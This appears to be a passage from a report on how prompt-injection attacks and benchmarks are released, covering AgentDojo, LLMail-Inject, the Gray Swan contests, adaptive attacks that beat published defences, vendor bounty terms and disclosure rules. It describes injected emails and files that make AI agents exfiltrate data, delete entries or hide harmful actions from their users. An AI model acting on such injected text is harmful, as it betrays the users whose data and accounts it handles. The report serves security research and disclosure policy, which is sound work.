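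Publishing the simple prompts therefore probably led to little additional misuse, because they were already public and needed no skill. The stronger prompts from Collu's team, however, gave authors something that the prompts already in circulation lacked. None of the cases described above shows anyone using them to cheat. Conferences could check by searching their submissions from before and after August 2025 for the distinctive markers. Finding the markers only in the later papers would be much stronger evidence of copying than the dates alone, though some authors could still have learned about them elsewhere.

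## Prompt-injection benchmarks: open, gated and held-back test sets

The 18 prompts that Lin found in manuscripts became test material for other researchers because anyone could copy them. Larger collections of attacks, called benchmarks, let researchers compare many AI systems under the same conditions. Benchmark builders must decide who may read the attacks. Some publish everything, some share the attacks only with approved applicants, and others keep them private and run the tests themselves. AI researchers debated a similar choice in 2019, when OpenAI hesitated to release a language model.

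### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 wrote unusually convincing text for its time, and OpenAI, worried about misuse, released it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The smallest version, with 124 million, came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the model size increased. OpenAI developed the plan along the way, announcing in May that it would release the model in stages, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

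Four outside research organisations studied the full model before its release. In August, OpenAI wrote that their findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plans for the full model.

In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although one of the outside teams had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. People surveyed gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest model's, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI also released a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text, and admitted that adversaries could use it to learn how to evade detection.

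The absence of known misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, so a capable group didn't have to wait for the official release.

### What changes when the release is a set of attacks

OpenAI could release a weaker version of GPT-2 first and watch what people did with it before releasing a stronger one. Releasing a small part of a set of attacks doesn't limit the danger in the same way, because an attacker needs only one that works, and a random hundred from a collection of ten thousand may well include one. The danger depends on which attacks still succeed against products in use.

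Publication can also make a benchmark less useful, whereas GPT-2 was just as useful to its first users after everyone else had it. Once a benchmark's attacks are public, a developer can train a model on them, and a good score no longer shows how the model would handle an attack it hadn't seen. Delaying release doesn't solve this, since a set released two years late may be safe mainly because it is no longer a useful test.

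Benchmarks can also be divided into their components. A typical prompt-injection benchmark contains a simulated inbox or folder, an ordinary request from a user, a harmful action the attacker wants, a program that checks whether the action happened, and the attacks. Only the attacks are directly useful against a victim. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

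*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an open environment for testing AI agents that use tools. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected hostile emails through a public contest and released them all. The security company Gray Swan ran two other contests and withheld most of the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which produced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Access to the prompts in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) is gated.

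| Dataset | Size | What anyone can obtain | Who can use the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks and 629 test cases at launch | The environment, tasks and checks | Nothing withheld |
| LLMail-Inject | 208,095 different prompts | The prompts, the contest software and all but one of the defences | Microsoft keeps one commercial classifier but published its results |
| Agent Red Teaming | 4,700 attacks in 44 scenarios | A paper with examples | The owners, who planned a private leaderboard |
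| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 2,679 attacks in 41 scenarios | The test software and 95 attacks | Two government institutes hold all the data, AI companies hold part of it, and others can ask for a test |
| Malicious-code prompt bank | 1,554 prompts | The code, once the final paper is ready | Researchers whose requests the owners approve |

### Open release

AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. In one kind of test, the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails, while an attacker wants it to send calendar entries to an outside server. Placeholders mark where the attacker's text goes, such as in an email or a file. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether an email went out or money moved, so the result doesn't depend on a language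 model's judgement.

According to the AI security company Invariant Labs, AgentDojo's test suite has no fixed injections built into it. Researchers can therefore share the environment without sharing a particular payload, and each can add new attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports testing 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo. The researchers would have needed the owners' help to do this with a private benchmark.

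LLMail-Inject also contains the attacks. The 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not requested. They knew which defences they faced. To succeed completely, an email had to reach the model, get past the defences and trigger a message with the right recipient and content. Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase did all three.

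The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase. One new defence blocked the first phase's attacks and paraphrases of them. No submission beat GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when the organisers combined all the defences. Against weaker combinations, participants still found thousands of new emails that triggered the message. Microsoft's updated text classifier recognised 68% of the successful triggers from the first phase and 49% of those from the second.

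Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the data has a "clear dual-use risk". They released it to support testing defences, training against attacks and running further public contests. They cite the second-phase result as a sign of the data's defensive value, but that result is reassuring only for products with a similar combination of defences.

Their later experiments show how useful the collection is to both defenders and attackers. They had a model rewrite successful emails for new purposes, and the rewritten emails made GPT-4o upload a file to an attacker's server in 28% of tests and delete calendar entries in 45%. They also had GPT-5.4 sort the second phase's successful attacks into 12 families and write 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The researchers published the instruction they gave the model, so small companies that need new tests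 and fraudsters who need new attacks would not have to write their own.

### Attacks that only the owners can run

Nearly 2,000 people took part in Gray Swan's first contest in March and April 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks through outside content, such as documents or log entries, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat itself.

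Zou and colleagues selected up to five strong attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. They tested these attacks on 19 models, and most violated their own rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. They planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, "to prevent overfitting to known attacks and active misuse". Overfitting here means that a model resists familiar attacks without becoming more resistant to others.

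A revised version of the LLMail-Inject paper criticises the outcome, saying that the contest's dataset remains unreleased. It also says that *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), which used crowdsourced attacks to compare 34 models, published only a subset of its lower-quality attacks. Researchers who want to study the strongest attacks in either collection therefore have to ask the owners or run another contest.

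The second Gray Swan contest added a requirement that attacks be concealed. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the model's final answer, which matters to anyone who reads AI summaries. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A real attacker would probably succeed less often, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger.

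Dziemian and colleagues ran every attack in the benchmark against every suitable model to help decide what to publish. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a freely downloadable model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The team published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model, meaning one that outsiders can use only through its vendor.

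This is a more sensible way to limit harm than publishing a random sample, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers tested each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed on a second try even against the model they had originally beaten, so a single failure is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. An attack that works one time in five would fail single tests on ten models about 11% of the time, if the results were independent. Second, the selection leaves out the most informative attacks, so a company with a fairly resistant model might pass all 95 tests and learn almost nothing about its weaknesses.

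Outsiders also can't check the scoring of the private attacks. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, a language model judged the final answer, and the researchers had not used this data to adjust the pass mark. Anyone can download LLMail-Inject, reread the emails and dispute a label, but only Gray Swan and its partners can do that for most of the attacks in the Gray Swan data.

The contest's partners include companies whose models were tested. Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models were the most resistant. Participants saw the models under random names, which makes favouritism difficult, and nothing in the results suggests any. A sceptical competitor still has to take much of the ranking on trust.

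Access is also unequal. Each participating company receives the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and can train its next model to resist them. Gray Swan responds by continuing to collect new attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company had held the contest six times by August 2026, and then ran a three-week bounty for attacks on finished agent products. New contests make memorised attacks less useful, but the prizes alone cost about $40,000 in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

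### Gated access

The malicious-code prompt bank has access rules that would suit a document-processing benchmark, though its own prompts ask a model directly for code and don't test document processing. Its compilers took the prompts from four published benchmarks and labelled them to separate requests for working malware from requests for security knowledge. They restrict access to "bona fide researchers" who work on safety and defence, citing dual-use risk. The maintainers of the four original benchmarks get 14 days to review the release before any access opens.

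The gate protects less than it seems to, because every prompt comes from a benchmark that was already public. It mainly withholds how the prompts are sorted. This still has some value, because without the sorting, a person looking for requests that produce working malware has to search the original collections.

Applicants for the *ReasoningShield* (2025) dataset, which supports the detection of unsafe reasoning by AI models, must state how they intend to use the data and agree to ethical guidelines. *AutoRed* (2025), a method for generating attack prompts, requires users to accept a responsible-use policy. Its researchers also removed illegal and highly sensitive content beforehand, which protects people even if a user lies about their intentions.

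No agreement can recall a leaked copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. A few thousand attacks fit in a small text file, which is even easier to pass on.

Gated access also gives whoever controls it power over critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discusses auditors who receive early access to a model and might fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access. The same problem could arise with an attack dataset if a vendor helped decide which researchers could use it. However, a board would take time and money, and a small university team may have trouble finding members.

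### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A developer with a list of public attacks can train a model to resist them or add each one to a filter. This improves the benchmark score even if the product could not withstand a new attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the gap between reported scores and resistance to new attacks can be for 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

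The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence instead of reusing a fixed list. In one method, a language model kept rewriting an attack to raise its score, much as in Zhou's experiment on hidden review prompts. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the adapted attacks.

Two of the defences changed the prompt to help a model keep to the user's request. AgentDojo's stock attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also tested four programs that try to detect malicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

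Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, appears in several of these studies. Stock attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against it 2% of the time. LLMail-Inject tested it on emails from its contest, and 32% triggered the unwanted message. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their AgentDojo attacks to the model, they succeeded 96% of the time. The email result comes from a different task, so it can't be compared directly with the other two. But those two come from the same environment, and a buyer who saw only the 2% would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

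Overfitting may explain the gap, but the adaptive attacker also gets many more attempts and sometimes receives information that a real attacker would lack, such as a detector's confidence score. A criminal who sends one poisoned invoice to a company may never learn why it failed. The 96% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

Keeping the attacks secret stops developers from memorising the test set, but the set is still a fixed list, and a product can pass it and then fail against someone who studies that product. Nasr and colleagues could expose these weaknesses partly because AgentDojo's environment was open and let them insert their own attacks. A private leaderboard that accepted models but not new attacks would not have allowed this.

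Nasr and colleagues concede that others could misuse their method, but argue that silence would be more dangerous because companies would go on deploying defences that only appeared to work. This is a strong argument for publishing the results and the general method. It is a weaker argument for printing examples of successful attacks, as they did, with some shortened, because a defender could understand the findings without them.

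Public attacks are still useful to developers who handle them carefully. Contest participants often submit small variations of the same idea, so a random split of the data puts near-copies in both the training set and the test set. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting LLMail-Inject by team and phase instead, so that a defence trained on one group's attacks is tested on another's.

### A release schedule for a document benchmark

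Suppose a research group has built a benchmark of 500 contracts, invoices and CVs that use 20 mechanisms to hide content from a reader. In 400 files the hidden content is a made-up fact, and in the other 100 it is an instruction that steers at least one model. The group puts 200 of the made-up-fact files into a public practice set and keeps the remaining 300 files as a held-back test set. Different people write the two sets, so that the held-back files are not just variations of the public ones.

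The group could then release the work in these steps:

| Step | What triggers it | What goes out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, day 0 | The group has repeated each failure on the current version of a product | An explanation of the 20 mechanisms, a canary for each, and the files that fooled the recipient's own product | Vendors and the maintainers of extractors |
| Publication, day 90 | The date given in the notice arrives, or somebody else publishes or uses the mechanisms first | The paper, canaries, test software and practice set | Everyone |
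| Private testing, from day 90 | A developer or auditor asks for a test | Scores for each mechanism, but no files | The applicant |
| Access to files, from day 90 | An outside reviewer approves an application and the applicant signs an agreement | The held-back files | Researchers who need to study the files themselves |
| Retirement, after about a year | A new held-back set is ready | The old made-up-fact files and the instructions that no longer work | Everyone |

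The publication date doesn't depend on a complete fix, because the PDF standard permits many of these differences and some may never disappear. The group could allow one 30-day extension if a vendor names a specific change and a test that would show whether it works. Each vendor receives only the files that affect its own product, so one careless recipient can't leak the whole collection. Gray Swan similarly gives each company the attacks on its own models.

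Although the practice set contains no instructions, someone could misuse it by replacing a made-up certificate with a more profitable false claim. To avoid making this easy, the group publishes only finished files and keeps its generator private.

At publication, the group also posts a cryptographic hash of the held-back set, a short code calculated from the files. Any change to the files would change the code, so when the group releases the files a year later, outsiders can confirm that they are the ones it used and then check the scoring. This reduces the main drawback of secrecy, though outsiders have to wait.

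Private testing needs a limit, perhaps four runs a year for each product. With unlimited runs, a developer could keep making small changes until the score rose, gradually fitting the product to files the developer had never seen. The group also compares each product's scores on the two sets. If a product resists 190 of the 200 practice files but only 120 of the 200 held-back files with made-up facts, its developer has probably fitted it to the practice set, and the group should report the lower score.

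The instructions need a stricter test before release than one failed attempt, as the 95 Qwen attacks show. The group could try each instruction 100 times on every major product then in use. If an instruction fails every time on a product, the group can be about 95% confident that its success rate there is below 3%. Instructions that still work, or would work again after a trivial change of wording, stay private.

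The group should also say in advance what would change the plan, as OpenAI did in August 2019. If a held-back file leaks, the group retires that set early and warns users not to compare later scores with earlier ones. If someone uses the practice files in a real fraud, the group tells the affected vendors and postpones the release of the retired files until it knows which part of the published material helped the fraud.

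## What vendors, conferences and laws require

Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, dated 20 November 2026, a researcher who sets a deadline for a fix forfeits any bounty. This would apply to a research group that gave Microsoft 90 days, as in the release schedule for a document benchmark. If the same group submitted its work to a conference, the organisers might expect it to share files that Microsoft wanted to keep private.

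### Which document attacks count as security flaws

Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection in an AI system by what the attacker gains and whether the user has to act first. A flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it requires no action from the user and Important if the user has to do something, such as click a link. Microsoft lists attacks that only influence the model's output as a separate kind of impact.

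EchoLeak fits this scheme easily because it could have exposed a company's emails and files. Måløy's Word attack is harder to classify because it altered a report but sent nothing to the attacker. It could count as a privileged action, since Copilot edited the file with the user's permissions, or as manipulated output. Microsoft opened a case and tried two mitigations despite the ambiguity.

Li's budget attack fits even less well, because it contains no instruction. The closest category in Microsoft's scheme is input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input so that the model gives a wrong answer. But in Li's attack the model answered correctly from the text it received, and the extractor caused the error. An employee sorting reports might think the chatbot just got a number wrong. Microsoft treats inaccurate answers as content-related issues, which its staff mark as in or out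 of scope for investigation without rating their severity.

A researcher can make that mistake less likely by describing the attacker and the decision the attacker wants to change, and by including the extracted text. It also helps to show that the same model answers the same question correctly from a clean extraction, as Li did.

Google launched a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, alignment issues and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Google treats these as content issues and wants people to report them through each product's feedback function. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of prompt injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises someone's email and sends the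 summary to the attacker.

The two reports are compatible if Google excludes prompt injection itself but pays researchers for attacks that use it to cause harm. According to SecurityWeek, the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. The table applies both companies' rules to document attacks.

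| What the attack does | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a user's files to the attacker | Critical or Important | Eligible for a bounty |
| Changes a user's stored data | Critical or Important if Microsoft considers it a privileged action | Eligible for a bounty |
| Changes only a summary or an answer | Manipulated output or a content issue | Probably a matter for product feedback |

The reward for a bug depends more on its effect than on the product it affects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Gmail, Drive and the Gemini apps among the flagship products that earn the highest rewards. A researcher might therefore earn a large payment for a malicious Drive file that steals a document, but nothing for one that makes Gemini misstate a contract. The misstatement could easily cost the company that signed the contract more than the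 theft would.

A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separates vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to a useful feature. Google thought it should often keep such a feature but add protections against exploitation at scale. This distinction suits extraction divergence better, because text extraction is a useful feature that search and accessibility depend on. But the focus on scale fits spam better than fraud, since altering a single invoice can be profitable enough to justify the effort.

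### Reports that leave no public record

Liu and Ming sent their findings to seven vendors through security, safety or product-feedback channels. When a security team accepts a report, it usually opens a case that the researcher can follow, and it may later issue a CVE and an advisory. Someone who submits product feedback instead generally gets no identifier to cite and no agreed publication date, and customers get no public record of the problem.

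Microsoft's arrangement is better than a feedback box alone. Researchers can report content issues through the same portal as security flaws by choosing "AI derived harm" as the impact. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft asked bounty hunters to click the thumbs-down button under the answer and then file a report in the portal with the conversation number. Engineers could then look up the exchange, and the researcher also had a case in the portal.

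The lack of a record makes later changes hard to interpret. *Semantic Integrity Failures in Document-to-LLM Supply Chains* (Liu and Ming, 2026), a revised version of their PDF study, compares successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were each exposed to 21 of the 25 mechanisms, and GPT-5.5 to 18. The three that stopped working all hid text by its position or size. OpenAI may have been responding to a report or changed its PDF software for an unrelated reason. Without an advisory, a customer still using GPT-5.4 can't tell from the version number that a newer version closed three gaps.

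Customers cannot assume that a more capable model reads PDFs more safely. Liu and Ming tested three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and all three were exposed to the same 15 mechanisms. An identifier for an extraction flaw would need to name the document's route to the model.

Researchers can fill in part of the missing record themselves by publishing the date of each report and the route they tested, or by asking MITRE for a CVE, as Boucher and Anderson did.

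### What a Microsoft bounty pays and what it costs

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays awards of $250 to $30,000. The top amount is for flaws such as code injection. Prompt injection falls under a category called inference manipulation, which has a listed maximum of $8,000. An injection that affects only the attacker normally earns nothing.

Microsoft also doesn't usually pay for flaws that the security community already knows about, or for types of flaw that it is already trying to mitigate broadly. The first exclusion could cover white text, which is one of the best-known tricks in the field. Microsoft could use the second to decline to pay for a reworded prompt that defeats a mitigation. Researchers may therefore have little financial reason to test whether mitigations fail, even though customers need to know when they do.

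Microsoft 365 Copilot had its own bounty programme from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. Måløy first reported the Word attack on 6 March, but the published accounts don't mention him taking part in the event. For flaws outside its specialised programmes, Microsoft offers standard awards of $5,000 for a complete report of a Critical flaw and $2,500 for an Important one.

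In return, Microsoft requires the researcher not to tell third parties about the flaw, or include it in a paper under review or a conference submission, until Microsoft has fixed it. After the fix, the researcher can publish a general description but must hold back detailed exploit code for another 30 days. This works well enough for an ordinary bug with a scheduled patch, but not for a flaw that the PDF standard permits.

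A researcher can accept these terms without intending to, because Microsoft treats submitting any vulnerability as acceptance. Anyone can opt out of the bounty programme by email, and researchers who plan to set a deadline should do so before they report. Opting out may cost an academic little, because Microsoft pays bounties for public-sector staff, including those in education, to their employer.

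Opting out does not cancel the licence that comes with a submission, which gives Microsoft a permanent right to copy, modify and distribute whatever the researcher sends. If a benchmark's owners attached their held-back test set, they would give Microsoft permission to share it, so they should send only what Microsoft's engineers need to reproduce the failure.

Microsoft's rule on third-party software creates a worse problem. Microsoft will pay for a flaw in someone else's component if it affects a Microsoft service, but only if the researcher has not reported it to the component's developer. If an open-source extractor inside Copilot mishandled a font, its maintainers could fix it for every product that uses it, but the researcher would lose the bounty by telling them. The Cambridge researchers saw a similar conflict between bounties and reporting through CERT/CC, and Microsoft's terms make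 the conflict explicit.

Microsoft has also restricted contacting employees directly, a method that worked for Trojan Source. Participants must now discuss the details of unpublished cases only through Microsoft's portal, and may not press employees elsewhere to change a decision. A researcher who disagrees can ask for one further review, within 30 days. Some of this is understandable, since Microsoft also bans large volumes of reports that no human has checked. But if a reviewer mistakenly closes a report of an unfamiliar kind of flaw, it is now harder for the researcher to get that decision changed.

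### What researchers may test

Security testing can break laws against unauthorised access to computers, so vendors often publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. Microsoft considers research that complies with its bounty policy authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. It also promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of the policy, but it alone decides whether a violation was in good faith. It advises researchers to ask first when they are unsure.

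The promise binds only the company that made it. Copilot runs on OpenAI models, and Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in those models to OpenAI. A researcher studying document processing may need to test both companies' services to find out which one has the flaw. Liu and Ming found that GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 mechanisms through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A researcher who repeats this comparison needs permission from both companies.

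Microsoft also prohibits any use of a flaw beyond the initial proof of concept. This rule is presumably meant to stop someone who has broken into a system from exploring it. Read strictly, it could also cover Li's repeated trials and Måløy's tests after each mitigation, even though both researchers used documents they had made themselves. Anyone planning repeated trials on a live product would be wise to get Microsoft's written agreement.

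### Deadlines and the duty to share files

Researchers who set a disclosure deadline can copy well-known models. For many years CERT/CC's default was to publish 45 days after it first contacted the vendor, whether or not a fix existed. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day deadline and gave users another 30 days to install a fix if the vendor produced one in time.

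In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire. It gave no technical details. The team wanted to shorten the delay between a fix to a shared component and its release in the products that use it. Makers of document assistants face the same delay when they rely on someone else's extractor. The risk of early notice varies with the attack. An attacker could learn almost everything from "hidden text in Word files", but would still have most of the work to do after reading "font handling in PDFs".

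In the call for papers for its 2025 conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) said that waiting 45 to 90 days between telling vendors about a flaw and publishing it was consistent with authors' ethical obligations. It reserved longer periods for exceptional cases. Authors had to explain in the submission how they had handled the flaw or planned to handle it, but they could submit the paper before telling the vendor. Anyone bound by Microsoft's bounty terms would have had to wait until the flaw was fixed before submitting.

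Conferences also want other researchers to be able to check the work. In 2025, USENIX Security, another leading conference, began to expect authors to share their code and data by default and to justify withholding any of it. It also required a discussion of ethics. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has let authors withhold code unless it is central to the contribution, as in a new benchmark. That exception could apply to papers on document attacks, because their main contribution is often a set of attack files.

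A fixed-length embargo seldom conflicts with these rules for long. If a team notifies vendors the day it submits a paper and review takes four months, a 90-day embargo will end before the conference decides whether to accept the paper. The conflict arises when nobody has a fix and the embargo lasts until one exists.

In the version of their paper accepted for IEEE S&P 2027, Liu and Ming describe coordination with the vendors as ongoing and link to their benchmark and code, which anyone can download. In its published review, the programme committee lists the new public dataset as a contribution and gives the techniques and data as a reason for acceptance. Its only stated concern is that the scanner might flag harmless files. The reviewers may have discussed the timing of the release privately, but a team that reads the review for guidance will find praise for publishing the files and no mention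 of delaying the release.

A team that wants to withhold something can still use the exemptions. For example, it could release the canaries and the scoring software, explain that it is withholding the file generator because it produces convincing forgeries in bulk, and set a date for reconsidering. Reviewers could inspect the generator privately, which would give them more evidence than a bare statement that it is dangerous, but would also give more people access to it.

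### Legal duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. All three reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

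Whether this duty applies to an AI assistant depends partly on how people access it. The Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Word is software that people install, and Copilot can't edit a document in it without Microsoft's servers, so the servers probably count as part of the product. A chatbot that exists only as a website probably falls outside the Act. If the vendor also offers the chatbot as a phone app, as many do, the duty might apply to a flaw because of the app.

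A manufacturer's 24-hour deadline starts only when it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and a researcher's demonstration is not enough. Måløy reported no such evidence, so the Act gives Microsoft no deadline for a problem like his until somebody has used it against a victim. Researchers may report flaws voluntarily but have no duty to do so.

False readings are also likely to escape the reporting duty because users may not trace them to the manufacturer's product. A company that pays the wrong amount because a chatbot misread an invoice may blame the chatbot, the supplier or its own accounts department. Unless someone compares the extracted text with the page, the manufacturer may never receive the evidence that would oblige it to report.

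### A common report for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes changes that would help with several of these problems. Researchers would use a standard form to report AI flaws, including safety problems that a security team might turn away. Developers would accept a broad range of reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A shared system would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

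Microsoft's rules partly meet the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, since its portal accepts content issues and its safe harbour protects bounty researchers. But Microsoft won't pay for a flaw in third-party software that the researcher has already reported to that software's developer, which discourages the sharing that Longpre and colleagues want. Google sends content issues to product feedback, which is further from the proposal than Microsoft's handling of them.

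A standard report would need extra fields to be useful for document attacks. Besides the model's name, the recipient needs the file, an image of the page, the extracted text if the researcher can obtain it, how the file reached the model, and the document's length. Gemini's web chat, for example, failed Liu and Ming's tests only on a long file, so an engineer who tried a one-page sample would have closed the report as mistaken.

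## When publication helps auditors more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging whether a particular release will prevent more harm than it causes. Vendors' and conferences' rules affect what a researcher may publish, but they don't settle that question. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, when supporters and critics of the delay were both borrowing arguments from software security.

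### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication helps attackers only if they would not have got the knowledge without it and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the first condition counterfactual possession, which concerns whether attackers would have worked the method out themselves or learned it from other attackers. The second condition depends on whether attackers read research, how much of what they need it contains, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for attacks, for example by testing malicious files against a public scanner.

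Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. If the researcher releases a generator for a font trick instead of only an explanation, people who can't program can use it too.

The same conditions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. A company can fix a website once for all its users. In 2003, however, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the system of locks.

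Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that a paper adds little because similar work exists or will soon appear. Ten papers that each make an attack slightly easier can together make it much easier, even though each author can say that one paper hardly matters. This argument is a good objection to publishing an improved payload, but a weaker one to reprinting prompts that are already public.

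### Software flaws, AI research and documents

Software companies can often write a patch for a flaw within weeks and send it to users automatically, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing software flaws often improves security, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

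Shevlane and Dafoe are less optimistic about publishing AI research because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary human habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People can't easily stop recognising colleagues by their voices, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. They tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

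Some document attacks are easier to fix than others. If an extractor ignores a spreadsheet's number format, its maintainers can change the software, but nobody has a dependable patch for a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document. A researcher who finds a spreadsheet flaw can therefore rely on the precedent for publishing software flaws more safely than one who finds a persuasive prompt. Both attacks also exploit people's habit of asking for a summary to avoid reading the file closely.

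### Three policies and the objections to them

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) argues that withholding a finding leaves practitioners unaware of threats that determined attackers could discover on their own. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* adds that malicious hackers will always make time to rebuild unpublished code, while defenders may not have the time.

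Both arguments are about determined attackers. Other people would attempt fraud only if someone gave them a working tool, and Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all wrongdoers, including the less capable ones. The argument about defenders' time justifies releasing code, but the argument about awareness doesn't, because a description is enough to warn people.

**Coordinated disclosure.** Most customers can't repair a product themselves, so a fix helps them most, preferably before attackers learn the details. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. Parts of the software industry already work roughly this way. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for the programming platform Node.js, reports that 90% of patches in 2026 came out within the 30 days before the public advisory, compared with 41% in 2021. The share of advisories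 with no recorded patch fell from 44% to 6%.

The policy depends on the vendor accepting that there is something to fix. When Liu and Ming submitted their paper, two of the seven vendors had confirmed receipt or responded. The other reports were under review, unanswered or redirected to another team. If a vendor never replies, an embargo delays the warning to customers without bringing them a fix.

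Some details may never be worth publishing, such as the exact wording of a prompt that exploits a weakness nobody knows how to fix. Readers can understand the weakness without that wording. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how AI safeguards weaken during long conversations, withholds its successful prompts but offers the full materials to researchers on request. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes sharing full transcripts only with affected providers and, in confidence, with peer reviewers. They can also receive a cryptographic commitment to the data, such as a hash.

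A small company outside these groups still has nothing to test with. A commitment shows that nobody altered the data, but not that the researchers scored it correctly. Restriction can also leave out the people best placed to respond. The *ADVERSA* study notified no vendors because the general kind of attack was already public, but vendors could have used the exact prompts as tests.

### Estimating the effect of one release

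A researcher can apply a different policy to each item, so it makes sense to estimate the effect of one item released at one time:

*Net effect = loss that auditors avert − loss added by attackers who would not otherwise have had the item*

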